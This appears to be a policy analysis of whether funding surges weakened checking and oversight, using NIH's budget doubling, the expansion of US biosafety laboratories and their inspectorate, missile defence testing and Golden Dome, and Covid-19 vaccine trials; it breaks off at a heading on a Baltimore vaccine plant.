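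The result of the first experiment depends heavily on the model's assumption that the doubling used up political support in Congress and so helped cause the freeze. If Congress would have frozen the budget after 2003 anyway, skipping the doubling would have left NIH with less money. The model also fails to reproduce a drop in applications in 2007. It measures hours of research, so it cannot show whether the science or the reviewing got better or worse.

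### The quality of the research

The number of American biomedical publications rose steadily after 1999, but no faster than before. This is weak evidence about the doubling's effect, since a count of papers doesn't measure their quality and some of the research took years to appear.

In *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren came closer to measuring what a grant achieves. They used NIH applications from 1980 to 2000 to compare scientists whose proposals fell just above and just below the funding line. These proposals had nearly equal merit, so any later difference between the two groups should be due to the money. Jacob and Lefgren found that a standard grant led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%, and suggested that unsuccessful applicants often found money elsewhere. Most of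 their data come from before the doubling, and they did not measure how well reviewers judged proposals. Their result suggests that a mistake near the line did less harm than it might seem, at least while other money was available.

Nobody has shown directly that panels approved worse research because of the surge. To find out, outsiders would need the scores and the rejected proposals, which Sampat notes NIH has been reluctant to release. NIH also introduced new review criteria in 1997 and reorganised its panels in the early 2000s, so a measured change in quality could have several causes. In a shorter article, *Doubling Down* (2023), Sampat calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best", and suspects that the years of intense competition afterwards were bad for innovative research. He presents this as an instinct and admits it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise.

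There is also a good case for the doubling. By Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, NIH made more and larger awards while the money was rising and still funded about a quarter of proposals, so it did not have to lower its standards to spend the money. If the simulation correctly estimates the budget without a doubling, scientists also had about a decade of extra funding and could make discoveries sooner. According to Sampat, NIH money contributed to the late-stage development of about a quarter of important drugs, and nearly all drugs have at least indirect links to public research. Many of the trainees found work outside universities. In one group of postdocs who began in 1992 to 1994, more ended up in industry than in tenured research posts.

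### NIH's review of its own system

NIH began a study of its peer review in 2007 and published recommendations in February 2008. It proposed making applications much shorter than the usual 25 pages so that more reviewers could read each one. Panels would score every proposal, tell some applicants plainly not to resubmit, and treat revised proposals as new ones, which would end the queue. Reviewers would get training and more flexible terms of service. Lead scientists would have to spend at least 20% of their time on each grant, which would limit how many grants one person could hold. NIH also proposed examining whether its own funding rules had encouraged universities to expand too fast.

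The main changes took effect in 2009, when reviewers began scoring proposals in whole numbers on a nine-point scale. They marked each of five criteria (significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment) and gave an independent overall score. The new scale dealt with the false precision of the old scores, but the changes could not alter the ratio of applicants to money. In 2011 NIH funded 18% of applications for research project grants, compared with 31% in 1998.

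## High-containment laboratories after the 2001 anthrax attacks

In autumn 2001, while NIH's budget was still doubling, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and to people in the news media. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died. The government responded with a funding surge for biodefence, research on diseases that an attacker might spread deliberately. Much of the money went into laboratories secure enough to hold the microbes that cause these diseases. The checkers in this case are the inspectors who visit the laboratories to assess whether they can contain the microbes.

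### Biosafety levels and inspectors

US guidelines set out four biosafety levels, each a combination of working practices, safety equipment and building design. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 count as high-containment laboratories. Level 3 is for microbes, such as the anthrax bacterium, that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease. Staff enter through two sets of self-closing doors, and fans keep the air pressure inside lower than outside, so air leaks in rather than out. Level 4 is for the most dangerous exotic microbes, such as the Ebola virus. Staff handle them in sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply, and they shower before leaving.

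No federal law covers all high-containment laboratories. A 2002 law regulates "select agents", the microbes and toxins on a government list of severe threats. An organisation that holds one must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, or with the Department of Agriculture, which deals with threats to animals and plants. Inspectors visit before the first registration and at each renewal, every three years. A level 3 laboratory that works only on unlisted microbes, such as West Nile virus, does not have to register, and the national safety manual is not binding. NIH sets rules for genetic engineering at institutions it funds, but a committee at each institution does the reviewing.

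### How many laboratories, and how many inspectors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed the expansion for a decade. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) puts spending on new biodefence research after the attacks at $1 billion a year. Its best-known figure, 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008, includes only those at organisations registered with CDC. The Department of Agriculture had another 281, slightly fewer than in 2004, and nobody knew how many were unregistered. A "laboratory" could be one room or a whole suite.

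| CDC registrations and inspectors | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 210 | 237 | 238 | 242 |
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 782 | 1,086 | 1,176 | 1,362 |
| People with security clearance for access | 8,335 | 9,603 | 10,134 | 10,473 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 29 | 31 | 27 | 28 |
| Oversight budget ($ million) | 14.2 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.3 | 12.1 |

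The number of laboratories more than tripled, but the work in them probably grew much less. The number of people with clearance, who include support staff and workers in lower-level laboratories, rose by only 24%. Part of the early rise in laboratories may be older ones registering, because full registration became compulsory only in November 2003. Still, many new laboratories were built. State public health services had 71 level 3 laboratories in 2002 and 139 a year later. For most of the previous 50 years, only CDC and the US Army had run level 4 laboratories. By 2009 there were seven, with plans for 13.

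How much the inspectors' workload grew depends on the measure. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of cleared people for each inspector rose by 11%, the number of organisations by 44%, and the number of laboratories nearly threefold. The number of organisations is probably the best guide to the number of visits, but each visit also covered about twice as many laboratories. To keep the number of organisations per inspector at its 2004 level, CDC would have needed 40 inspectors in 2008, but it had 28.

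CDC's oversight budget meanwhile fell by 15%, to little more than 1% of the new research money. The surge increased the oversight work while a separate budget decision limited the staff available to do it. GAO found no evaluation of whether inspections got worse as a result.

### A boom without an owner

GAO's central finding was that several agencies had paid for laboratories over several budget cycles, but none was responsible for tracking the total number or the combined risk. Each agency judged only its own needs, as did states, universities and companies. When GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies in 2007, all 12 said they did not know how many high-containment laboratories the country had and that tracking the number was not part of their mission. Registered organisations had to assess the risks of their own laboratories, but nobody combined these assessments.

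A country can build more laboratories than its inspectors can handle even if nobody is careless. An agency deciding whether to fund a laboratory weighs that laboratory's benefits against its risks. It has no reason to ask whether the country has enough inspectors for all the new laboratories, because another agency pays for inspectors. No agency had the power to slow the building of biodefence laboratories until there were enough inspectors. During Apollo, NASA's head could in principle have slowed work on the spacecraft in this way, because NASA paid for both the spacecraft and the government's inspectors.

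An increase in the number of laboratories can raise the national risk of an accident even if no laboratory becomes more dangerous and no owner sees any change. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in any year. The chance of at least one such accident nationwide is then 34% a year with 415 laboratories and 74% with 1,362. Each laboratory would have to become more than three times as safe to bring the national risk back to where it was.

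The White House's science office rejected this reasoning. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), the office's officials denied both that the number of laboratories had grown and that overall risk had risen. The first denial is hard to defend, since the number of registered laboratories at levels 3 and 4 had reached 1,495 by 2010. GAO replied to the second that any laboratory with some risk of an accident adds to the total risk, which is true if everything else stays the same. But a new laboratory could lower the total if it took over work from an older one that was more prone to leaks, and the small rise in cleared staff is consistent with some work having moved this way.

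Split budgets also create a problem later. NIH's infectious disease institute paid for 13 regional level 3 laboratories and two national level 4 laboratories at universities. It also helped with running costs, but the universities had to pay part of the maintenance costs and compete for research grants to keep the buildings in use. By then the freeze had made NIH grants much harder to win.

### Whether growth explains the accidents

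If rapid growth made laboratories less safe, new ones should have had more accidents than old ones. In *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), GAO told Congress that the risks would be greater at new laboratories with less experience. Two years later, it wrote that nobody knew how the risks at new and old laboratories compared. GAO had chosen a few incidents for close study because they were well documented and differed in kind, so they can't be used to estimate accident rates. Its experts also thought it very likely that many incidents went unreported.

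One of the cases in GAO's review was the anthrax letters. In 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher who had died the week before, was the sole culprit. If the allegation is right, the most harmful misuse of a laboratory in the review came before the funding surge.

In February 2006 a microbiologist at Texas A&M University became infected while cleaning a chamber after an experiment with airborne *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a flu-like and sometimes severe illness. She had long experience with tuberculosis but was neither trained nor authorised to work with *Brucella*. CDC inspectors who made a routine visit 13 days later noticed nothing, because she was not yet ill and the university had not told CDC about the airborne experiments. Tests identified the infection in April, but the university did not report it, although the law required it to. CDC learned of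 the infection a year later, after a watchdog group came across the case in documents about something else. Inspectors then found that several workers had elevated levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever, which the university had not reported either. CDC suspended all select agent work at the university, which paid a $1 million fine.

Training and reporting failed here. Hasty expansion may have contributed, since universities added more laboratories than any other sector, going from 120 CDC-registered level 3 laboratories to 474 in four years. But the infected woman was an experienced scientist, and the inspectors arrived on schedule. A larger inspection team would probably have missed the infection too, since it would have relied on the same incomplete information from the university. Money may have discouraged reporting. GAO mentions the fear of losing grants as one possible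 reason why institutions don't report accidents, and a university that has put up buildings in the hope of grants has more to lose.

In June 2007 lightning struck near CDC's new level 4 building in Atlanta. Builders digging next door had earlier cut a cable that earthed the building, and CDC's facility managers had not noticed. The lightning tripped the circuit breakers, which also cut the building off from its backup generators, and the fans that keep the air pressure low stopped for about an hour. The laboratories did not yet contain any microbes. In January 2008 builders damaged the earthing again, and CDC did not repair it until the following week. That July a bird flew into a transformer and a backup generator failed, which stopped the fans in buildings with level 3 laboratories.

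CDC was one of the most experienced operators in the country, but its expansion helps to explain the first failure. The building was new, construction beside it damaged the cable, and its full backup power had to wait for other projects on the campus. More select agent inspectors would not have helped, because CDC had not yet registered the building and inspectors had no role there. Building codes did not require anyone to monitor the earthing either.

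In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads easily among livestock, appeared on farms near Pirbright in England, where several laboratories worked with the live virus. Investigators found cracked and leaking drains with tree roots growing into them. They suspected that contaminated waste water had seeped into the soil and that vehicles had carried infected mud off the site, but they never confirmed the cause. Nobody tested the pipes regularly, and there was a dispute over who should maintain a key pipe.

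The American funding surge cannot explain the condition of old drains in Britain. The accident also happened under a regulator with a clear legal duty, because Britain required a licence for work with animal pathogens. It is better evidence of what neglected maintenance can do than of what a funding surge does, and maintenance matters for the American laboratories as they age.

In July 2014, CDC reported a potential anthrax exposure and, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, halted shipments of high-hazard material while it reviewed its practices. That same month, NIH found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storeroom on its campus. CDC reported the accidental shipment of a specimen contaminated with H5N1 bird flu in August and a potential Ebola exposure in February 2015. In 2015, the Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories had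 mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years.

Experts consulted for GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) thought that federal inspectors had paid too little attention to whether laboratories' procedures worked, and some thought this may have contributed to the releases of 2014 and 2015. Officials replied that verifying procedures was the laboratories' job. Inspectors spent much of their time counting vials and checking records, even making sure that a "Rob" in one document matched a "Robert" in another. Counting vials could miss a theft, because a thief could take a little from a vial and grow more. No laboratory had reported a theft since 2003.

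Congress had built the programme in response to terrorism, so the attacks that brought the money also led inspectors to focus on theft. The accidents came from unsafe work, which extra inspectors with the same checklists would not have caught by counting more vials. Growth is a weak explanation for failures at long-established federal laboratories, although it is impossible to say whether those failures became more common. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how often, between 2003 and 2015, laboratories had failed to kill microbes completely before using them or sending them elsewhere.

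### Changes in oversight up to 2026

In 2009 GAO asked the National Security Advisor to name one body to assess how many laboratories the country needed, what combined risk they posed and what oversight they required. The White House's security staff refused, saying this was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security", and did not explain further. The science office called a single assessment of all the laboratories unnecessarily broad and cumbersome, but supported regular reviews of biodefence research needs.

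According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, a national register would help planning but add little security, while strict licensing might add security but slow research on treatments. In 2013, GAO settled for a narrower request for reviews, and marked it as fulfilled after the science office reported that it had carried them out. In July 2014, GAO again told Congress that no federal body was responsible for strategy and oversight across all the laboratories.

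The inspectorate eventually grew. In 2017 CDC had 51 inspector posts, 44 of them filled, for 238 registered organisations. Each inspector covered about five organisations, compared with nearly nine in 2008, though the 2017 figure includes some organisations without high-containment laboratories. The number of organisations had levelled off in 2006, but CDC and the Department of Agriculture were still adding inspectors in 2016 and 2017.

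In 2016, 27% of CDC's inspection reports missed the 30-day target, down from 36% the year before, and the slowest took 224 working days. Late reports can delay fixes for safety faults. Because the Department of Agriculture was short of staff, a security specialist had to inspect ventilation systems.

Both agencies also owned laboratories that their own programme regulated. They had agreed in 2015 that CDC would lead inspections of the Department of Agriculture's laboratories, but the department's inspectors led at least three of those inspections because officials overlooked the agreement. GAO made 11 recommendations in 2017 and now lists all of them as implemented. Each agency leads inspections of the other's laboratories, and the two train inspectors jointly and schedule visits by risk. After a separate 2016 GAO review of federal laboratories, the Department of Agriculture began requiring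 all laboratory incidents to be reported to senior officials within two working days.

These reforms mostly concern registered or federal laboratories. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to extend its rules from genetic engineering to all laboratory research with biohazards, including ordinary disease-causing microbes. The rules would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, even projects NIH doesn't fund, and would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. Local committees would remain central to the review process. NIH also asked how to persuade institutions it doesn't fund to follow the policy voluntarily.

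## US missile defence after 2002

Between late 2001 and the end of 2002 the Missile Defense Agency, which develops US defences against ballistic missiles, got a funding surge, an exemption from the Pentagon's normal rules for buying weapons, and a deadline from the president. It then put interceptors into service before showing that they worked. The agency paid for most of the testing as well as for building the systems, so it did not have the split budgets that weakened oversight of the biodefence laboratories. The money, the exemption and the deadline arrived months apart and did not affect all the agency's programmes equally, which helps to separate their effects.

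### How an interceptor works

The agency's central programme, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, aims to protect the United States from a small long-range missile attack, such as one by North Korea. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) describes how an interception would unfold. Satellites detect the heat of a launch and alert commanders. Radars track the objects that the missile releases to help distinguish the warhead from spent rocket motors, decoys and debris. Soldiers then launch an interceptor, which consists of a booster rocket and a "kill vehicle". The booster flies towards a predicted meeting point and releases the kill vehicle above the atmosphere. The kill vehicle uses its own sensors and thrusters to steer into the warhead at a combined speed of about 10 kilometres a second, and the collision destroys both.

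Each step depends on the one before, so good results for separate parts do not show that the whole system works. Showing that requires an end-to-end test, in which the radars, the control software and a production-standard interceptor work together against a target.

### Money, exemptions and a date

Congress gave missile defence between $2.8 billion and $4.1 billion a year during the 1990s, and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2001, according to *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. For fiscal 2002, which began in October 2001, Congress appropriated $7.8 billion, a rise of 63%. The budget then stayed between $7.4 billion and $9.4 billion for ten years. Some of the increase may reflect programmes that the Missile Defense Agency took over from the armed services.

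On 2 January 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, signed a memo that turned the missile defence organisation into an agency with more freedom in how it bought weapons, according to Washington Technology's *Ballistic Missile Defense Organization gets agency status* (2002). Military commanders normally have to specify in detail what a new weapon must do. Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002) reported that the memo exempted the agency from this rule and from reporting on schedules and costs. The memo also meant that the Pentagon's independent operational test office would no longer supervise many of the agency's tests. Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said the usual oversight had often meant intrusive paperwork and overlapping requests for information.

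The normal rules would apply only once the agency handed a system over to one of the armed services. Until then, GAO explains, the agency's director could change the goals for cost, quantity and performance without asking a more senior official outside the programme. A later law required the agency to tell Congress about significant changes, but let the director decide which changes were significant.

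Outsiders kept some influence. Congress told GAO to audit the agency every year, and the operational test office had a seat on a Pentagon advisory group. But according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003), members of the group at first complained of poor access to information and staff. In April 2002 they questioned the need for a successor to a cancelled naval programme. The agency planned to brief them further but never did, and went straight to Aldridge for approval. Members said their access later improved. According to POGO's *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, the test office also lacked complete access to the agency's test documents, which worried critics.

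The deadline came last, in December 2002, when President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding a first system in 2004. The agency planned to expand it by the end of 2005. Rumsfeld said it would be "a very preliminary, modest capability".

### From a planned sequence to concurrency

The agency's plan for developing its systems had eight stages, numbered 0 to 7, and sensibly had engineers finish each stage before starting the next. It also let the agency field a system early, from stage 3 onwards, by doing all the remaining work at the same time. The ground-based programme was at stage 3 when Bush gave the order.

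| Planned stage | What the ground-based programme did |
|---|---|
| 0–1: choose the components and assess whether their technology is mature | Chose boosters that had not yet flown in the version it meant to field |
| 2: finish the design | Went on changing the kill vehicle's design during production |
| 3: build and test the first complete components | Reached this stage by December 2002 |
| 4: finish developmental testing | Put interceptors in silos in 2004, before a successful flight test of that version |
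| 5: assess what the whole system can do | Had no successful end-to-end test by the end of 2005 |
| 6–7: complete fielding and activate the system | Had ten interceptors available for use by the end of 2005 |

In April 2003, 17 months before the first fielding date, GAO warned that the agency was assembling the system from immature parts and had tested it only with prototypes and stand-ins, in undemanding conditions. Agency officials replied that they had to develop the technology and design the system at the same time to meet the president's date.

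### GAO's 2006 audit

In March 2006 GAO compared the first system with the agency's plans.

| Measure | Planned | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Successful flight tests by September 2005 (fiscal year) | 9 | 2 |
| Ground-based interceptors delivered by September 2005 (fiscal year) | 10 | 4 |
| Ground-based interceptors available by December 2005 | up to 20 | 10 |
| Cost of the first system | $6.7 billion | $7.7 billion |

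Not all of these shortfalls came from rushing. An explosion at a supplier's plant held up the rocket motors for one type of booster. Most of the extra $1 billion went to keeping the fielded equipment running, a cost officials said they could not fully estimate at first. The total would have been higher if the agency had not postponed some work to the next two-year phase. The main contractor for the ground-based system overspent its fiscal 2005 budget by $365 million, or 25%, which is a clearer sign of trouble. The kill vehicle accounted for $102 million of this, and GAO blamed poor quality control and technical problems.

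The most serious shortfall was in flight testing. The agency had planned three attempts that year to hit a target with a ground-based interceptor. It made one, and the interceptor did not leave its silo. Another interceptor had failed to launch in an earlier test that did not involve hitting a target. After the second failure, the agency postponed the other attempts and rebuilt its test plan. It had hit targets before, but always with prototype or substitute components. It estimated the system's performance with computer models but lacked the flight data to check them.

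Investigators traced two failures to poor quality control. In December 2002 a kill vehicle did not separate from its booster because vibration had broken a pin in an electronic circuit. To make the part easier to produce and more reliable, engineers had removed the foam that steadied the circuit board, and the contractor had not tested the part well enough to find the weakness. In the failed attempt of fiscal 2005, two of the three arms that held the interceptor in its silo did not retract fully. One part had corroded, and workers had fitted shock-absorbing blocks of an outdated design. The agency's deputy director for technology pointed out that the corroded part had faced harsher conditions than its designers intended. The agency's quality staff thought simple checks would have caught both faults.

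The quality office's audits in 2005 found wider problems. The main contractor had not told the kill vehicle's manufacturer to use parts proven to survive in space. Some drawings did not include the latest design changes, and the records for one component were inconsistent about which part it contained. Nobody was testing the kill vehicle in the vacuum and temperatures of space, or putting it through formal acceptance tests. The auditors concluded that nobody could determine how reliable the design was, and that the contractor could not build a consistent product.

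Programme officials told GAO that they had known for some time that quality control was weak, but that the faster schedule had left little time to deal with it. They recommended taking the first nine of the ten interceptors in service out of their silos to replace questionable parts.

### The repairs

The agency's quality director now reported directly to its head. Quality staff moved into each main contractor's plant, with full access to its operations and documents. Government contract inspectors made compulsory checks during manufacture and could waive one only with the quality office's approval. Anyone could report a problem through a free telephone line.

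The agency also changed its criteria for bonuses. For fiscal 2005, the main ground-based contractor could earn $407 million in bonuses, of which only $9 million, about 2%, depended on quality control and supplier management. The agency paid $2.1 million of that $9 million. For fiscal 2006, it made good industry practice the main criterion for the entire $302 million in available bonuses. It also wrote new quality standards into its contracts. The ground-based contractor estimated that meeting them would cost about $280 million, though at least one other contractor agreed to meet them at no extra charge.

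The new test plan required more ground tests and began with simple flights. In December 2005 an interceptor launched and released its kill vehicle without trying to hit anything. The plan scheduled the first attempt against a realistic target for the fourth flight. It cost about $115 million, which the agency took from money meant to bring two radars into operation.

GAO welcomed these changes but noted that nothing would stop the agency from overlapping development and production again. It recommended following the planned order of work and using clearer criteria to report changes to Congress. The Pentagon only partly agreed with the first recommendation and rejected the second, saying its existing reports were adequate.

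### The second interceptor

The agency had already committed to more concurrency. In 2004, before it had finished developing the first interceptor, it approved production of an improved version. The new version failed in its first two attempts to hit a target. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012), the failure of January 2010 was due to a quality problem. In December 2010 the kill vehicle reached the target and picked out the right object, but missed because of a flaw in the instrument that senses the vehicle's motion. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), an article on the critical blog Mostly Missile Defense, points out that the first failure had hidden this flaw, so engineers discovered it more than two years after deployment began.

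By then the agency had received 12 of the new interceptors. It had used two in the tests and expected to pay about $18 million to repair each of the other ten. The cost of the flight tests needed to prove the new version rose from $236 million to $976 million. That covered the two failed tests, an investigation, a flight without a target and another attempt to hit a target.

More inspectors might have prevented the first failure but probably not the second. The investigators concluded that ground tests could not reproduce the conditions in which the kill vehicle operates. Only a flight test would have exposed the flaw, and the agency could have run one before starting production. Each flight test costs so much that the agency has to rely on computer models for most questions about performance, but the models also depend on flight tests. By 2012 the agency had collected only 15% of the critical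 data the models needed, and it did not expect to have the rest until sometime between 2017 and 2022.

The test record improved. The first version of the interceptor hit a target in 2006, two years after the agency began putting it in silos. The redesigned second version hit one in June 2014, and in May 2017 an interceptor hit a target of intercontinental range for the first time. In fiscal 2019 the agency launched two interceptors at one target, a test it had originally planned for 2011.

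The Missile Defense Agency's test planning remained poor. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) found that the agency had carried out only 37% of its planned flight tests on schedule over the previous decade. In fiscal 2019 it completed two of the seven tests it had planned and eight that it had added later, so the low figure partly reflects changing plans rather than a lack of testing. Late development work and a shortage of targets and ranges also contributed. An independent review commissioned by the Pentagon recommended six changes in 2022.

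### Was early fielding worth it?

Supporters of early fielding argued that some protection soon was better than full protection later, since even an imperfect interceptor might stop a missile. GAO accepted that concurrency was probably the only way to meet the president's date, and that some overlap is reasonable, such as ordering slow-to-make parts early. Richard Lehner, a spokesman for the Missile Defense Agency, also made an industrial argument, telling The Washington Times (2012) that it was "not practical to suspend suppliers" until all the flight tests were complete.

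Critics replied that nobody knew how much protection the country had bought. In 2011 the Missile Defense Agency's director described the early interceptors as "more akin to prototypes" than to production missiles. Michael Turner, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on missile defence, complained in 2012 that the "political timeline" did not match the scientific one.

Concurrency also makes it less effective to fire several interceptors at a target, the usual remedy when each one is unreliable. Suppose each has a 30% chance of hitting. If their failures are independent, four interceptors have a 76% chance of at least one hit. But if the 30% is the chance that their shared design works, four do no better than one. Interceptors built before testing are especially likely to share a fault, as the ten with the defective motion sensor did. Early fielding therefore probably gave some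 protection, but less than the same number of interceptors would have given if their failures were independent, and commanders had little basis for estimating how much protection they had.

### Deadline, exemption or money

Comparisons between the agency's programmes suggest that it fielded untested weapons mainly because of the deadline. An airborne laser and a newer type of interceptor had the same exemption and a share of the same budget, but no early deadline for fielding. GAO found that both programmes were working on their technology before committing to a final design. Both were delayed, and the laser went over budget, but neither put untested weapons into service.

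In the 1990s, the programme for THAAD, a defence against shorter-range missiles, was under pressure to field the system early. Eight of its first nine flight tests revealed problems, which reviewers blamed partly on inadequate ground testing and poor test planning. The programme was nearly cancelled in 1998. A new manager had the team prove each step before starting the next, which led to successful tests. In December 2006, the agency gave in to new pressure for speed and ordered THAAD units before the design was stable. The first unit was more than two years late.

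The same deadline did less damage to the Navy's Aegis missile programme than to the ground-based interceptor. The programme delivered all eight missiles planned for fiscal 2005. It made only one of the three intercept attempts planned for that year, but that attempt succeeded, as did the next, in November 2005. Aegis used existing warships and radars, so it had less new technology to prove.

GAO judged that concurrency was "dictated by the directed fielding date and enabled by considerable flexibility". Without the exemption from normal rules, an official outside the programme would have had to approve major changes of plan, though a Pentagon official was unlikely to block a presidential order. The exemption probably mattered more for the second interceptor, which the agency did not intend to have ready until 2009. The original deadline therefore cannot fully explain why production began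 before flight tests, and outside approval might have slowed that decision. The exemption has also long outlasted the emergency that justified it, since a later Department of Defense directive still provides for "nonstandard approaches" to setting requirements and buying missile defences.

There is much less evidence that the funding surge was to blame. It helped the agency to buy interceptors before finishing the tests, which a programme with less money might not have been able to afford. Rapid growth may also have contributed to the weak quality control that existed before the deadline was set. The pin broke in the month of Bush's order, too early for the deadline to have caused the fault, but the larger budget had by then been in place for just over a year. However, GAO blamed time pressure, not a loss of testers or a workload too large for them. The budget was also slightly lower in fiscal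 2003 and 2004 than in fiscal 2002, though it rose to $9.0 billion in fiscal 2005. Testing kept falling behind schedule long after the surge had ended.

### Golden Dome

In May 2025, President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a much larger missile shield for the United States. It will connect existing radars and interceptors with new ones. The Pentagon wants a first version working by the summer of 2028 and the whole system by 2035.

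Most of Golden Dome's money has come from outside the regular defence budget. In 2025 Congress gave it nearly $25 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. By comparison, the Missile Defense Agency's regular request for fiscal 2026 was $10.2 billion, according to Military Times' *Missile Defense Agency’s FY26 budget targets homeland missile defense* (2025). For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for another $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million in regular funds, as DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports.

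This makes the funding fast but unreliable. In August 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee said that relying on reconciliation threatened the programme's success. It proposed about $9.8 billion in regular funds instead and asked for an independent estimate of the total cost. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

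The first two large tests focused on software and on the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests. But officials have released few details, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the tests were. The operational test office has also had fewer staff since the Pentagon cut it in 2025. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year. Those tests depend on fiscal 2027 money that Congress had not approved by mid-November, and Holmes said the programme had already committed all the money it had received.

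## Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 the US government was under even more pressure to release Covid-19 vaccines quickly than it had been to field missile interceptors, with a shorter deadline and thousands of people dying every week. It paid companies to start making doses early, but nobody outside a trial received a vaccine until a large trial had shown that it worked. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that funding surges always weaken checking. But in the same emergency, a vaccine plant in Baltimore ruined hundreds of millions of doses, and most trials of Covid treatments were too small or too badly designed to be useful.

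### Paying before the results

On 15 May 2020 the government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments to produce 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021. The departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Other totals are higher, probably because they cover different periods and contracts. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* puts funding for development and advance purchases at more than $18 billion, and *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* counts $29.2 billion in purchase orders.

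Developers normally test a vaccine in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety in fewer than 100 people, phase 2 involves dozens to hundreds, and phase 3 involves hundreds to thousands. Companies tend to wait for the results of one phase before starting the next, partly because each phase costs more than the last. They also put off large-scale manufacturing, since a vaccine that fails its trial has no buyers.

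Warp Speed paid for manufacturing while the trials were still running. This was concurrency, as in missile defence, except that the doses stayed in storage until the trials were over. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw the doses away and lose its money, but the public would never have received them.

It also spread the financial risk over six vaccines that used three different technologies, so a fault in one technology could not ruin them all. Some of the bets failed. Sanofi and GSK had to delay their vaccine in December 2020 because it produced a weak immune response in older people, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never authorised AstraZeneca's.

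Moderna, Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca, Novavax and the Sanofi–GSK partnership took Warp Speed money for development. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech only sold doses to the programme, although the German government gave BioNTech development money. The United States agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine.

Money accounted for only part of the time saved. GAO found that at least half of the companies began phase 1 before finishing certain animal studies, relying on data from similar vaccines or running the studies alongside the trials. One company reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks instead of the usual six months. Another did not look for the lowest effective dose. But every company collected early safety and antibody data from a small group before giving its vaccine to thousands of people.

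### The trials and the rules

The FDA set its main requirements before anyone knew the trial results. In June 2020 it told companies that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of Covid cases compared with a placebo. The lower end of the statistical margin of error also had to be above 30%, so that a lucky result in a small trial would not be enough. In October it added that companies should have followed at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose. This rule made it almost impossible to authorise a vaccine before the November election, and the FDA published it despite resistance from White House officials.

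The two leading trials, run by Pfizer and Moderna, enrolled about 43,500 and 30,400 people. Each company assigned half its volunteers at random to the vaccine and half to a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the staff assessing them knew who had received which. The companies then waited for people to catch Covid in everyday life. In Pfizer's main analysis, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill, so the vaccine had prevented about 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. Moderna's figures were 11 and 185, which gives 94%. In both trials the lower end of the margin of error was close to 90%. The FDA authorised both vaccines for emergency use in December 2020.

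While a trial was running, only an independent monitoring board of outside experts could see the results for each group, and it could recommend stopping the trial if the vaccine seemed harmful or useless. Pfizer appointed its own board, while the government-funded trials shared one set up by NIH. The government had invested heavily in AstraZeneca, but in March 2021 the shared board warned health officials that the company might have used outdated data when it announced an efficacy of 79%. The warning was made public, and within days the company published a slightly lower figure of 76%.

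Most of the people needed to run the trials were already in place. NIH combined four of its research networks, most of which had been set up to study HIV, into a single network for Covid vaccines. Planning began in April 2020 and the network was working by May, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*. The network used similar trial plans and standardised laboratories for the different vaccines so scientists could compare the results.

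The trials had limits. Applications for a full licence typically include six months of safety data, although most side effects appear within six weeks. Even a very large trial can miss a rare reaction. Early monitoring of the public found 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. At that rate, the chance of even one case in a trial that gave 40,000 doses would have been little more than one in three. The trials had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. A longer trial of the same size would still have been likely to miss such a rare reaction, which is why regulators keep monitoring vaccines after release.

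### The Emergent plant in Baltimore

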